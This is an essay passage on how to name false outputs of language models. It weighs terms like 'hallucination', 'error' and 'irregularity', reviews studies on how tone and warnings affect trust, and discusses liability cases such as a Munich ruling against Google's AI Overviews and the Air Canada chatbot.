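Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that AI can't "make up" facts, doesn't make "mistakes" and doesn't actually answer questions, because such language masks how these systems differ from human cognition. That would leave us with phrases like "undesirable output". But output can be undesirable because it is ungrammatical, offensive or false, and even a true answer can be undesirable, for instance if it reveals someone's home address. The phrase also doesn't specify who finds the output undesirable. Someone about to post a birthday card needs to know that the date the model gave them is false. Calling the date "false" doesn't imply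 that the model has a mind, since we also use the word for sentences in old almanacs.

Bender's earlier suggestion, "synthesized ungrounded text", is more specific but has the opposite fault. It excludes the false answer "1978", which is grounded in the annual report, and can include answers that are true by luck.

Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, keep the word "error" but follow Wittgenstein in dividing false outputs into two kinds. An *error* is a mistake we can understand someone making, such as a friend giving the wrong year for moving house. An *irregularity* violates the basic certainties that make language meaningful, so users find it incomprehensible, as they would if the friend sincerely insisted that he was born on 45 July.

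The distinction between errors and irregularities helps with the plausibility condition in definitions of hallucination, since an irregularity is a false answer that hardly anyone would believe. But all five of our cases are errors. People act on a false date, a former prime minister or a misprinted year because these answers are easy to understand. The distinction separates the strangest outputs from the rest but leaves the more dangerous ones in a single category.

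### How readers react to false answers

Most of the evidence on how much the choice of word affects readers is indirect. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) reviews work that associates seeing AI as humanlike with misplaced trust and inflated expectations, among experts as well as novices. Much of that work concerns interfaces, such as a voice assistant's name and simulated personality. The word "hallucination" could plausibly have a similar effect, but this work doesn't show that it does.

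The evidence about the tone of the answers themselves is better. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar's finding that a conversational chatbot made people more likely to trust misinformation, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". The conversational style weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgment. Liao and Sundar also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical.

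In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people fact-checking tools alongside a chatbot and found that some always checked its answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended on the person rather than the chatbot's tone, but a warm tone made people agree more with incorrect answers. This supports Shao's argument in *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) that we need to study how people receive false answers as well as how models produce them, since an authoritative style may invite trust.

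Warnings have had mixed results. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning made people better at spotting the false answers without making them much more doubtful of the genuine ones. In a separate experiment with 508 people, a disclaimer about uncertain training data made no significant difference to trust in a chatbot that gave information about sunscreen.

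These experiments varied the chatbot's manner or added a warning, but they did not vary the name for the error. A direct test would show everyone the same false answer, describe it to different groups as a hallucination, a guess or a factual error, and then ask how much they trust the chatbot and whom they blame. Without such results, claims that "hallucination" misleads the public are reasonable guesses about psychology.

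### Who is responsible for a false answer

Critics of "hallucination" also argue that it protects companies. Pantsar and Fabry note that OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that the word might suggest human qualities, but kept using it. They suspect a "sleight of hand" that hides a product's weakness. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues more broadly that humanlike language leads people to treat AI systems as independent decision-makers, even though people and institutions build and deploy them. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) worry in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* that such language lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

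The suspicion about OpenAI's motive is unproven, and researchers were using "hallucination" years before ChatGPT. The broader point seems right, but it is at least as strong an objection to "lie" and "bullshit", since both make the model sound to blame.

Courts can assign responsibility for a false answer without deciding what to call it. In June 2026, Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) reported a Munich judgment about the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). The court held that the summaries were Google's own words, so Google was liable for them. It refused to treat them as protected search results, and Google planned to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German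 Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) notes that there are still relatively few rulings on such questions, so it is too early to call this the general rule.

If the reasoning stands, the publishers will need to show only that the statement was false and that it was Google's, not whether the model guessed, misread a web page or repeated someone else's accusation. Engineers will still need to know the cause to prevent it from happening again.

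Other cases have put the responsibility on the people and companies using the model. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund policy that its customer service chatbot had invented. The year before, a US judge fined a lawyer who had filed a brief full of cases invented by ChatGPT. The airline and the lawyer both had a duty to check the output, whatever went on inside the model. The judge in the second case, P. Kevin Castel, used a plain word for the citations, "bogus".

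### Describing a false answer without a contested label

A description can leave out the disputed words if it gives the facts that people use to choose between them. It needs the standard by which the answer is false, the kind of confidence that someone measured, and any test of whether the model could have answered correctly. It should also mention which of these nobody measured, because readers tend to fill the gap with whatever "confident" means to them. For the birthday, it might read:

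In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates without hedging: 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are false, since the birthday is in autumn. The published exchange includes neither token probabilities nor a stated confidence, and three attempts with one wording are too few to show that the model couldn't give the right date.

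Suppose someone later asked the question in 30 other wordings and the model gave the true date in 25 of them. The last sentence of the description would have to change, because the model evidently could produce the date, but the rest would still be correct.
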